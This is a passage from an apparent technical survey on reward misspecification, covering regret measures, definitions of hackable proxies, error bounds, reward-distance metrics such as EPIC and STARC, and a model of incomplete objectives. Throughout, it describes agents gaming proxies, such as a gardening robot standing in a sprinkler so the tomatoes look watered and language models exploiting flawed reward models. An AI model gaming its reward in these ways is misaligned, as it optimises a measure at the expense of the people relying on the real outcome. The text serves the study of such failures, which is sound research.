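The definition assumes that only one policy maximises the proxy. Under the school's cap on payment, practising and repeating tie, so regret can be anything from 0 to 40.

One response is to assume the worst and report 40. Laidlaw and colleagues do this when they define a proxy as hackable if at least one of its optimal policies has a lower true return than the base policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly distinguish mazes where every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true reward from mazes where at least one such policy loses more than a chosen amount. They call the second kind "possibly" distinguishing because a particular mouse may do better. The proxy gives no more reward once the mouse has visited the corner, so a mouse that then looks for the cheese gets the same proxy return as one that sits still.

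The alternative is to average over the ways of breaking the tie, which requires a probability for each. Neth mentions both options and leaves the details for later work. Sometimes the training method determines the probabilities. If the designer adds a bonus for acting randomly and gradually shrinks it, the capped tutoring program ends up splitting its time equally between practising and repeating, with a true return of 30 and a regret of 20. If the designer instead penalises departures from a base policy that never repeats, the program ends up always practising, with a regret of 0.

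Using the worst case makes sense when the designer doesn't know how the optimiser breaks ties or can't tolerate a bad outcome. But it can be very pessimistic. If a proxy gives the same reward for everything, all policies tie, so its worst-case normalised regret is 1, the same as for a proxy that ranks the worst policy first.

### What the proxy's choice is compared with

Regret compares the proxy's choice with an ideal that may never have been on offer. Neth has an example with two attributes, say happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, in which other comparisons give quite different answers. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and resources limit them to combinations with

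$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Each additional unit of an attribute requires twice the resources of the one before. True value is $x + y$, but the proxy is $x$ alone because beauty, $y$, is hard to measure.

The true optimum divides the resources equally. Then $2^x = 2^y = 10$, so both attributes are about 3.32 and true value is about 6.64. The proxy's optimum puts as much as possible into $x$. Beauty ($y$) is then 0 but still uses $2^0 = 1$ of the budget, which leaves $2^x = 19$ and a true value of about 4.25. Regret is therefore about 2.40. The worst feasible point has a value of 0, so normalised regret is 0.36.

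Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6. Optimising the proxy lowers true value by 1.75. If the world starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, optimising the same proxy raises true value by 0.25. The regret is 2.40 in both cases, so optimising a proxy can raise true value even when the regret is large.

Neth calls regret the ideal proxy loss, and calls the loss against the status quo the actual proxy loss. They differ by the room for improvement that existed at the start:

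$$\underbrace{2.40}_{\text{regret}} = \underbrace{0.64}_{\text{room above }(3,3)} + \underbrace{1.75}_{\text{loss from }(3,3)} = \underbrace{2.64}_{\text{room above }(2,2)} - \underbrace{0.25}_{\text{gain from }(2,2)},$$

up to rounding. The room for improvement can't be negative, so regret is always at least as large as the loss against the status quo.

The two losses are relevant to different decisions. Regret is the most true value a designer should give up to replace the proxy with the true objective. Neth shows that if finding out how to measure beauty reduces true value by $c$, doing so is better than optimising the proxy exactly when $c$ is no more than the regret. The loss against the status quo shows whether optimising the proxy is better than doing nothing. Suppose $c = 3$. Finding and optimising the true objective then yields 3.64, while optimising the proxy yields 4.25, so the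 proxy is the better of the two. From (2, 2), optimising the proxy is also better than doing nothing, but from (3, 3), the designer should do nothing and keep a value of 6.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the base policy as the reference point instead of a starting state. They call it reward hacking when training on the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy. Whether a result counts as reward hacking therefore depends on the choice of base policy as well as on the proxy. A weak base policy is easy to beat, so choosing one can make a proxy with a large regret look successful.

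Skalse and colleagues generalise this to any change of policy that does not lower the proxy return. They measure how much true return is lost by moving from the first policy to the second. Ordinary regret is the special case in which the first policy is optimal for the true reward and the second is optimal for the proxy. Their measure also covers training that starts from a mediocre policy and stops early.

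Loss can also be measured against the highest true return reached during optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues call this measure the normalised drop height. They rescale true return so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, train at increasing levels of optimisation pressure, and compare the highest true return at any level with the true return at full pressure. (The printed formula subtracts the peak from the final value, so it gives the drop as a negative number.) They tried four more complicated measures of the same effect, found that all five were highly correlated, and kept the simplest. By this measure, true return dropped in 19.3 per cent of their runs.

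The drop height measures only how much true return the designer could have kept by stopping at the right time, so it can be zero even when the proxy is poor. For example, if true return rises steadily and levels off at 0.3, the drop is zero but the normalised regret is 0.7.

It also depends on the optimiser's route. In Neth's example, the optimiser could start at (2, 2) and raise $x$ with unused resources, sacrificing $y$ only when those run out. True value would then rise to 6 at (4, 2) before falling to 4.25. Or the optimiser could go straight to the proxy's optimum, trading $y$ for $x$ from the beginning, and true value would rise slowly all the way.

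| The proxy's choice falls short of | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| the true optimum (regret) | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| the starting point | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| the peak, if $x$ rises first | 2.34 | 1.75 |
| the peak, on a straight path | 1.75 | 0 |

If an optimiser starts at (3, 3) and raises $x$ first, it passes within 0.06 of the true optimum, so stopping it there would avoid nearly all the regret. If it takes the straight path instead, the true return is never higher than at the start, so the best choice is not to optimise at all.

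In experiments with language models, the trusted score often peaks and then falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a model trained on medical questions, with answers scored against lists of criteria. The trusted score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 points, which implies that the trusted score ended at about 28 per cent, only about 3 points below its peak. The widening gap is a warning sign, but most of the widening comes from the rise in the proxy score. In a second task, on science questions, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak.

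Some researchers report only the best checkpoint, the saved version of the model with the highest trusted score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows full training curves and notes that they reveal late reversals that best-checkpoint summaries hide. Someone who can't see the trusted score during training can't identify the best checkpoint and may well deploy the last one.

Finally, we can compare the proxy's result with what the designer would have achieved with no information about the true reward. A school with no idea which activity teaches most could pick one at random, and would average (20 + 50 + 10)/3 = 26.7. Optimising the proxy gets it 10, so in this case the school would do better on average by choosing at random. Karwowski and colleagues' curves include a comparison of this kind, because they start from random behaviour.

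*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that if any reward might be the true one and the agent can't learn which, every policy has a worst-case normalised regret of at least one half. This is because reversing the sign of the reward swaps the best and worst policies, so a policy with a normalised regret of $p$ under $R$ has $1-p$ under $-R$, and one of these is at least a half.

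Ordinary regret therefore includes losses that a policy could have avoided only by knowing what nobody could have known. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines regret against the best informed policy and gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, the first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and the second to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. An agent that can't tell the worlds apart before acting must have regret that keeps growing in at least one of them. Comparing the proxy's choice with the best uninformed policy excludes this unavoidable regret.

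### Estimating regret when nobody knows the optimum

Calculating regret requires scoring policies by the true reward and finding the policy that scores highest, and both are hard outside small problems. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation as intractable in all but the simplest tasks because it requires an optimal policy.

In a simulator, researchers write the true reward themselves, so they can score an agent on it. If the simulated world is small, a program can also compute the optimum exactly. In a larger one, researchers usually train a second agent on the true reward and treat its return as the optimum. That agent may not reach the true optimum, so this method tends to underestimate both the optimum and the regret.

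Laidlaw and colleagues trained a robot to water tomatoes in a gridworld where the proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The base policy had a true return of 5.86, and training on the proxy lowered it to 2.35. Training on the true reward, which they included as an upper limit, reached 8.54, suggesting a regret of 6.19. But training on the proxy with a penalty for departing from the base policy reached 9.17, so the regret from training on the proxy alone is at least about 6.8.

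In a test maze in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, agents trained on the true reward averaged −6.59 over nine runs, and agents trained on a reward learned from preferences averaged −5.04. Treating the first average as the optimum gives the learned reward a regret of −1.55, which is impossible because regret cannot be negative. Some of the difference may be luck, but the obvious explanation is that training on the true reward did not find the optimum.

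Using the highest return seen so far in a given world as an estimate of the optimum takes less computation than solving for it exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two methods in mazes where a mouse collects keys to open chests. When chests are rare, the mouse seldom earns a high return by chance, so the estimate is too low. A training method that used these estimates to find the mazes with the most regret did worse than one that picked mazes at random from the training distribution.

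The best return on record can also overestimate the true optimum. If a policy earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, its best run scores 10 but its expected return is only 5. Testing many policies and keeping the top score has the same problem, because that score is probably due partly to luck. Fresh runs of the winning policy remove this bias. Rutherford and colleagues take the same precaution when measuring poor performance. After finding the levels where an agent does worst, they run it on those levels again before reporting its success rate.

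Rutherford and colleagues also found that common approximations of regret can fail badly. In a simulated robot-navigation task, they collected 2,500 maps spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved. On solvable maps, regret should fall as the success rate rises. But one popular approximation, which subtracts the agent's forecast of its return from the best return it has had on the map, rose slightly with the success rate. They suspect that the forecasts were poor because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. Using the best past return also causes errors, because on a map the robot has never solved, that return is close to zero. The estimated regret is then also close to zero, even though the true regret may be at its maximum.

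For language models there is usually no true reward to write down, so researchers often let a stronger reward model play its part. Wen and colleagues fitted ten reward models to the same preference data, with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the reference and the other nine as proxies. From one base policy $\pi_0$ they trained a policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the reference and a policy $\tilde{\pi}$ on the proxy, with identical settings, and computed the share of the available gain that the proxy kept:

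$$\frac{J_R(\tilde{\pi}) - J_R(\pi_0)}{J_R(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_R(\pi_0)},$$

where $R$ is now the reference model. A value of 1 means that the proxy cost nothing, 0 means that the result is no better than the base policy, and a negative value means that it is worse. In Neth's example, with the starting point as the base, the proxy keeps 9 per cent of the gain available from (2, 2) and −272 per cent of the gain available from (3, 3). The second figure is so extreme mainly because there was little left to gain. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ falls short of the optimum, the denominator is too small, which makes a good proxy look better and a harmful one look worse.

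Errors in the reference model can make measured regret too small or too large. If the reference shares a bias with the proxy, such as favouring long answers, it overrates the proxy's policy and regret comes out too small. But a policy trained directly on the reference can exploit the reference's errors and score above its true value, which makes the estimated optimum too high and regret too large. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model on their reference reward because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

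Karwowski and colleagues suggest expert judgement as another way to evaluate true reward, though a potentially expensive one. Its errors can also go in either direction. Judges who miss a flaw that the proxy rewards will underestimate the regret, and judges who dislike an unfamiliar but good answer will overestimate it. Random disagreement between judges matters less, because it averages out over enough answers. Even perfect judges can score only the policies they are shown, so if the best of those stands in for the optimum, the measured regret is a lower bound. The loss against a base policy doesn't have this problem, because judges can score both the base policy and the new one.

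## Which errors in a reward cost return, and how much

Measuring a proxy's regret means training a policy on it first, which takes a lot of resources and is sometimes too late. It would be more useful to work out beforehand, from the errors in the reward itself, how much true return could be lost. This is easy if the designer can bound the error in every state and action. But designers usually know only the average error on some test data, which by itself guarantees very little about the loss.

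### A proxy that is nearly right everywhere

Suppose the proxy reward never differs from the true reward by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state and action. Over a whole run, the two returns of any given policy then differ by at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true return and $\tilde{\pi}$ the one with the highest proxy return. The regret splits into three parts:

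$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\tilde{\pi}) = \big[J_R(\pi^*) - J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi^*) - J_{\tilde{R}}(\tilde{\pi})\big] + \big[J_{\tilde{R}}(\tilde{\pi}) - J_R(\tilde{\pi})\big].$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher proxy return than $\tilde{\pi}$. Each of the outer brackets compares the two returns of a single policy, so it is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

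$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the regret is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100.

This is the tightest bound we can get from $\varepsilon$ alone. Suppose a single state has two actions with true rewards 0.51 and 0.49, and the proxy gives both 0.50. An optimiser that breaks the tie the wrong way earns a return of 49 instead of 51. It loses only 2 out of 100, but that is the whole difference between the best policy and the worst, so the normalised regret is 1.

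A small error can make an agent lose the entire optimal true return if the error adds up over many steps. Suppose an agent can finish a task for a single reward of 1, or wait beside it for nothing. If the proxy reward is 0.011 for each step of waiting and the discount factor is 0.99, then waiting forever has a proxy return of $0.011/0.01 = 1.1$. This is more than the 1 for finishing, so the agent never finishes. With a discount factor of 0.9, this would happen only if the bonus exceeded 0.1. The intermediate step in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* traps the agent in the same way.

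But many large errors are harmless. A proxy that is 5 too high everywhere has $\varepsilon = 5$ and no regret. Subtracting a constant from the proxy doesn't change any choice, so we can replace $2\varepsilon$ in the bound with the difference between the largest and smallest errors.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study problems such as answering prompts, where the agent's answer doesn't affect the next prompt. In these problems, an error that is the same for every answer to a prompt does no harm, even if it varies between prompts. They compare fitting a reward model to the scores of answers with fitting it to the differences between scores for the same prompt. Taking differences cancels these errors. For a finite set of candidate models, this removes a term from the error bound that would remain with direct fitting no matter how much data was used. For linear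 models, neither method is always better, because differences can be noisier.

This doesn't carry over to longer tasks. An agent that can influence which state comes next will head for a state where the proxy reward is too high, even if it is too high by the same amount for every action there.

### Overestimates and underestimates

The uniform bound treats scores that are too high and scores that are too low alike. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that separates them. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of an option $x$ and $\hat{f}(x)$ its proxy value. The options can be anything, including policies scored by their returns. If $x^*$ is the best option and $\hat{x}$ is the one with the highest proxy value, then

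$$f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \min_x \Big( \underbrace{[f(x^*) - f(x)]}_{\text{suboptimality}} + \underbrace{[f(x) - \hat{f}(x)]}_{\text{underestimation}} \Big) + \max_x \underbrace{\big(\hat{f}(x) - f(x)\big)}_{\text{overestimation}}.$$

The minimum is small if the proxy gives a fair score to at least one good option, but the maximum is small only if the proxy doesn't overrate any option by much.

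Suppose there are three options.

| Option | True value | Proxy value | Suboptimality plus underestimation | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 9.1 | 10 − 9.1 = 0.9 | 9.1 |

An optimiser picks C and loses 10. Putting any option into the first part of the bound gives a valid result, so A gives 1 + 9.1 = 10.1. C makes the first part smallest, at 0.9, which tightens the bound to 0.9 + 9.1 = 10, the actual loss. Suboptimality plus underestimation simplifies to $f(x^*) - \hat{f}(x)$, which is always smallest for the option with the highest proxy value. The bound therefore exceeds the loss only when the proxy overrates some other option by more than it overrates the one the optimiser picks.

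To show that the bound is tight, Buckman and colleagues use two options worth 0 and 1 and a proxy that scores both at 1. If the tie is broken towards the option worth 0, the loss and the bound are both 1. Their proof breaks it towards the better option, which would make the loss 0. The uniform bound is the special case obtained by putting $x^*$ into the first part and limiting both kinds of error to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

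In the example, lowering C's proxy value from 9.1 to −100 would make the error about eleven times as large but reduce the loss to zero. Raising C's proxy value increases the loss only until C ranks first, and raising it further adds no more. Underestimates do cause loss if they affect every good option, but a roughly accurate score for one good option is enough to limit the loss.

Buckman and colleagues derived the bound for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't collect more. Such an agent estimates each policy's return from the records and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Guaranteeing a good result requires records that are informative about every policy, since any policy might be the one whose return is badly overestimated. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks come close to this worst case. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and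 the records contain little information about most of them, so the policy that looks best is probably a bad one whose estimate happened to be too high. This argument is informal, but it fits the overestimation that researchers often observe in deep reinforcement learning.

If overestimates lose more return than underestimates, it makes sense to accept more underestimates in order to have fewer overestimates. Suppose the agent subtracts $\alpha$ times its uncertainty about a policy from that policy's estimated return, where uncertainty is an upper limit on the estimation error. In the resulting bound, the uncertainty in the minimum has weight $1+\alpha$ and the uncertainty in the maximum has weight $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the maximum disappears, so a single good policy that the records cover well is enough for a good guarantee.

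Experiments on a small grid matched these predictions. On simple video games, where they had no usable measure of uncertainty, Buckman and colleagues instead penalised departures from the recorded behaviour. The unpenalised agent did well on varied records but badly on records from a near-optimal player, while the penalised agent coped with both. In the game Freeway, however, the penalised agent barely improved on copying the records, while the unpenalised one was nearly optimal for some mixtures of skilled and random play.

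### Why low average error gives no guarantee

If we add 1,000 options to the three above, each with a true value and a proxy value of 5, the mean absolute error drops from 3.4 to about 0.01. That is a more than 300-fold improvement by the standard usually applied to predictive models. The optimiser still picks C and still loses 10, so the lower average error doesn't help anyone who optimises the proxy.

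Testing a reward model on held-out data measures its average error. Checking that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under a base policy, the condition in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, also relies on an average. These averages weight each error by how often it appears in the data, while optimisation moves the policy towards the places where the proxy is highest.

An average can still give a guarantee if the data cover the right behaviour. Suppose that neither $\pi^*$ nor $\tilde{\pi}$, at any step, visits any state and action more than $K$ times as often as they appear in the data. If the average error on the data is $\bar{\varepsilon}$, the average error along either policy's path is at most $K\bar{\varepsilon}$ per step. The earlier argument then gives

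$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2K\bar{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma},$$

a form of bound that also appears in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. With 1,003 equally common options and one decision to make, an optimiser that always picks C visits it 1,003 times as often as the data do. So $K = 1{,}003$ and the bound is $2 \times 1{,}003 \times 0.01007 = 20.2$. With only the original three options, $K = 3$ and the bound is again 20.2. The extra options lowered the average error and raised $K$ by the same factor.

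In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low expected error on the data guarantees low regret. They also prove that, for any fixed error level, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

The two results are compatible because "sufficiently low" depends on the data. If every state and action has a probability of at least $p$ in the data, then $K$ is at most $1/p$, and the bound above becomes small once $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is small compared with $p$. But if the designer fixes the acceptable error first, a bad policy may take actions whose probability in the data is lower than that error. A reward model that is perfect everywhere else can then score those actions far too highly and still be within the acceptable error. A language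 model can produce a huge number of different answers, most of them with a tiny probability, so the positive result is probably of little practical use there.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from the base policy, as it commonly does for language models. Suppose that in a single decision, a good action has a true reward of 1 and a bad one has 0, and the base policy takes the bad action once in 1,000 times. As in the tutoring example, training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength $\alpha$ multiplies the base policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward, and rescales them. With $\alpha = 1$, the trained policy takes the bad action half the time if the proxy scores it $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ higher than the good one. If the proxy scores the good action correctly, it overestimates the bad action's reward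 by 7.9, which adds only $0.001 \times 7.9 \approx 0.008$ to the average error on data from the base policy.

If the base policy takes the bad action once in a million times, the overestimate has to be 14.8 to outweigh the penalty, and the average error is 0.000015. As the action becomes rarer, the overestimate needed grows only logarithmically, while its weight in the average falls in proportion to the action's probability.

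The example works only if the proxy's scores can go far beyond the range of the true reward. If all proxy scores lie within a range of width $B$, the penalty keeps the bad action's odds from rising by more than a factor of $e^{B/\alpha}$. With $B = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, a probability of 1 in 1,000 rises to at most about 2.7 in 1,000. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so the penalty gives little protection.

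Poor coverage can also lower return in practice. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* reports an experiment in which a simulated point has to move around a wall to a goal. Policies trained on the true reward averaged a return of −5.19. Two reward models were learned from expert behaviour by a method that trains a policy alongside the reward. The policies trained alongside them scored −5.43 and −5.05, so the reward models looked fine, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished models scored −27.3 and −30.7. The likely explanation is that the models were accurate where the original policies went and inaccurate elsewhere. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, calls this a relearning failure and studies it experimentally in small discrete worlds and continuous control.

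### Unhackable proxies

A designer might want a stronger assurance, that raising the proxy return can never lower the true return, whatever route the optimiser takes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) < J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi').$$

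Otherwise the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Ignoring differences in weight can also be safe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the robot can count them equally without misranking any two plans. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, counting rooms ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, even though together they are worth only 2.5. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing the proxy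 keeps.

These proxies are unhackable because the robot chooses among eight fixed plans. Suppose it can also toss a coin to decide between cleaning the attic and doing nothing. The proxy that omits the kitchen is then hackable, because switching from cleaning the kitchen to tossing the coin raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the policy set includes all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same return. The polytope of occupancy measures makes this plausible. Policies with the same proxy return lie on one slice through it, and the slices for different returns are parallel. The same holds for true return. Unless the two returns increase in the same direction or one is constant, an optimiser at an interior point can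 raise one while lowering the other.

Narrowing the set of policies often doesn't help, because the theorem holds for any set with some volume. Examples include the set of all policies whose proxy return is within a fixed distance of the highest, and the set of all policies that are almost deterministic.

For finite sets of policies, on the other hand, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that at least two of the policies have different occupancy measures. Suppose the true reward is gradually changed into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Some pair must tie before any pair reverses, and the reward at that point is a proxy that never contradicts the true ranking. This guarantee covers the deterministic policies of a finite problem, because there are finitely many of them, but not the stochastic policies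 that most training methods pass through.

None of this determines how much true return is lost by optimising the proxy. Suppose the school from the tutoring example finds a better test, which gives 2 points a week for lecturing, 3 for practising and 1 for repeating. The true values are still 2, 5 and 1 new skills. A program that practises 45 per cent of the time and repeats 55 per cent of the time scores 1.9 on the test and teaches 2.8 skills, while lecturing scores 2 and teaches 2. The test is hackable because it ranks lecturing above a program that teaches more. But practising all the time maximises both the test score and the number of skills taught, so the regret is zero.

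An unhackable proxy can still lose true return. Among the robot's eight plans, the proxy that omits the kitchen is unhackable, but it lets the robot leave the kitchen dirty, for a regret of 1 out of 3. A constant proxy is unhackable with respect to every true reward, and optimising it can lead to any policy.

Optimising a hackable proxy can lose very little true return. A proxy within 0.0001 of the true reward everywhere is usually hackable, but with a discount factor of 0.99 its regret is at most 0.02 out of a possible 100. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues therefore supports their claim that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", but not their conclusion that such rewards "cannot be safely optimized". They acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to actual hacking. The definition also counts policies that an optimiser would almost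 never find. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little if the proxy would undervalue that outcome. They suggest ignoring disagreements between the proxy and the true reward below some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them.

### Distances between reward functions

The numerical difference between two rewards predicts regret poorly. Multiplying a reward by 1,000, or adding potential-based shaping, can change its values enormously without changing which policies are optimal. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards with nearly identical values that rank all policies in opposite orders.

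*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, that removes these irrelevant differences before comparing. It lets the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on $s$ and $a$, and replaces each reward by

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions from fixed distributions. Any potential added to $R$ cancels out of this expression. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It runs from 0 for rewards that are equivalent on those transitions to 1 for opposite ones.

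With a single state, the adjustment subtracts the mean. If all three activities have equal weight, the correlation between correct answers (8, 12, 30) and new skills (2, 5, 1) is −0.56, and the distance between them is 0.88. The better test (2, 3, 1) has a distance of 0.14 from new skills. But if the school's data include only lecturing and practising, the correlation between correct answers and new skills is 1 and the distance is 0, although the regret is still 40.

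"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions", which introduced EPIC, includes a reward called Mirage that was designed to test this weakness. Mirage matches the true reward for the point that moves around a wall, except that it gives an even larger reward near a distant spot, across the wall from where the point starts and off the best route to the goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward model learned from preferences.

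| Reward | Distance on random behaviour | Distance on expert behaviour | Distance on a mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks like the better reward on random or expert behaviour alone, because neither policy visits the spot often. On a mixture of the two, the point sometimes gets around the wall and then wanders near the spot often enough to reveal the error. A designer who didn't know about the spot would have no particular reason to choose the mixture.

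EPIC comes with a guarantee, which again depends on how well the data cover the two optimal policies:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R, \tilde{R}),$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. For the tutoring program, with equal weight on each activity, the right-hand side is over 1,000, although no policy has a true return above 50. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that regret vanishes as the distance does, for any environment that the data cover.

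EPIC ignores an environment's transition dynamics so that a distance measured in one environment stays valid in another. It therefore has to evaluate rewards on transitions that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such transitions because they lie outside its training data. It proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses the environment's actual transitions but has no regret bound.

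In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues use the transitions to remove another difference that doesn't affect any policy's return, which is how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes when its average reward stays the same. After removing this and any shaping, they rescale both rewards to the same size and measure the distance between them. This distance is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. Up to constant factors, it is the angle between the two rewards after projecting them onto the flat space that contains the polytope. In the tutoring example, the angle is 124 degrees between correct answers and new skills, and 16 degrees between the better test and new skills.

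This distance $d$ limits the loss from both sides. Consider every change of policy that does not lower the proxy return, and take the one that costs the most true return, as a share $\ell$ of the range between the best and worst policies. Then

$$L\,d \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; U\,d,$$

where $L$ and $U$ are positive constants for a given environment. The lower limit puts a size on the earlier theorem about hackability. Any proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward permits some harmful change, and the harm is at least proportional to the distance. For the better test, the worst change is from an equal mix of practising and repeating to lecturing. Both score 2 points, but the number of new skills falls from 3 to 2, a quarter of the range from 1 to 5. The regret from optimising the test fully is still zero, so a STARC distance can be quite pessimistic about a designer who trains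 to the optimum.

EPIC has no comparable guarantee, because the size of a reward can be very large while the range of returns is very small. STARC distances also correlated more strongly with regret in tests on random problems with 32 states and four actions. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same norms. Changing the norms raised the STARC figure to 0.873.

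In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, when the true distance was 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards sensibly, but a designer couldn't use the 0.90 to decide whether a proxy was safe.

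All these distances also need the true reward as a reference. If querying it often is impractical, a designer can measure the proxy's distance from a trusted stand-in instead. The proxy's distance from the true reward exceeds this by at most the stand-in's distance from the true reward. Someone still has to establish that last distance, using data that cover the policies an optimiser is likely to find.

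## Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of an incomplete objective

When a proxy leaves out something valued, it overrates the outcome more and more as that thing declines, with no natural limit. In the cleaning-robot example, the robot chose among eight fixed plans, so leaving out the kitchen could mean losing only one room out of three. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an optimiser that can keep taking resources from whatever the proxy omits. They prove that, under certain conditions, any omission can make the outcome arbitrarily bad if the omitted thing can fall far enough.

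Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, compares omitting relevant features from a robot's model with including irrelevant ones. A simulated robot takes orders from a person who sometimes chooses badly. It estimates from past orders how much the person cares about each feature of an action, and overrides an order if the estimate favours a different action. With ten irrelevant features in its model, the robot loses some value early on, but after 100 steps it does as well as a robot with the right model. If the model lacks features that the person cares about, the robot keeps overriding good orders, and it can do worse than a robot that always obeys.

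### The parts of the model

The model describes the state of the world by $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, called attributes, each of which measures something a person values. It has no policies, chance or discounting.

The function $U(s)$ gives the true value of a state $s$ and serves as the true reward. It is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same.

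A state is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Raising any attribute therefore uses resources, and lowering any attribute frees some. Once the resources run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another.

Each attribute also has a lower bound $b_i$. Hadfield-Menell interprets these bounds as limits from outside the system, such as changes in users' behaviour or regulation. For example, a website can make its users only so miserable before they leave. The feasible states are those that are affordable and respect the bounds:

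$$\mathcal{S} = \{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ s_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The proxy $\tilde{U}$ depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the rest are unmentioned. The only restriction on the proxy is that it is continuous and strictly increasing in the mentioned attributes, so the results apply even if the designer has weighted those attributes perfectly.

The optimiser starts from a state $s^{(0)}$ and changes it continuously:

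$$s^{(t)} = s^{(0)} + \int_0^t f(v)\,dv,$$

where $f$ gives the rate of change of each attribute. Every state along the way must be feasible. The proxy value must also approach the highest value that any feasible state has, or grow without limit if there is no highest value. The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), treats the optimiser as a black box beyond this, so a result has to hold for every route or for the worst one. This makes the results very general, but they give no information about timing. Optimisation may take a minute or a thousand years to become harmful.

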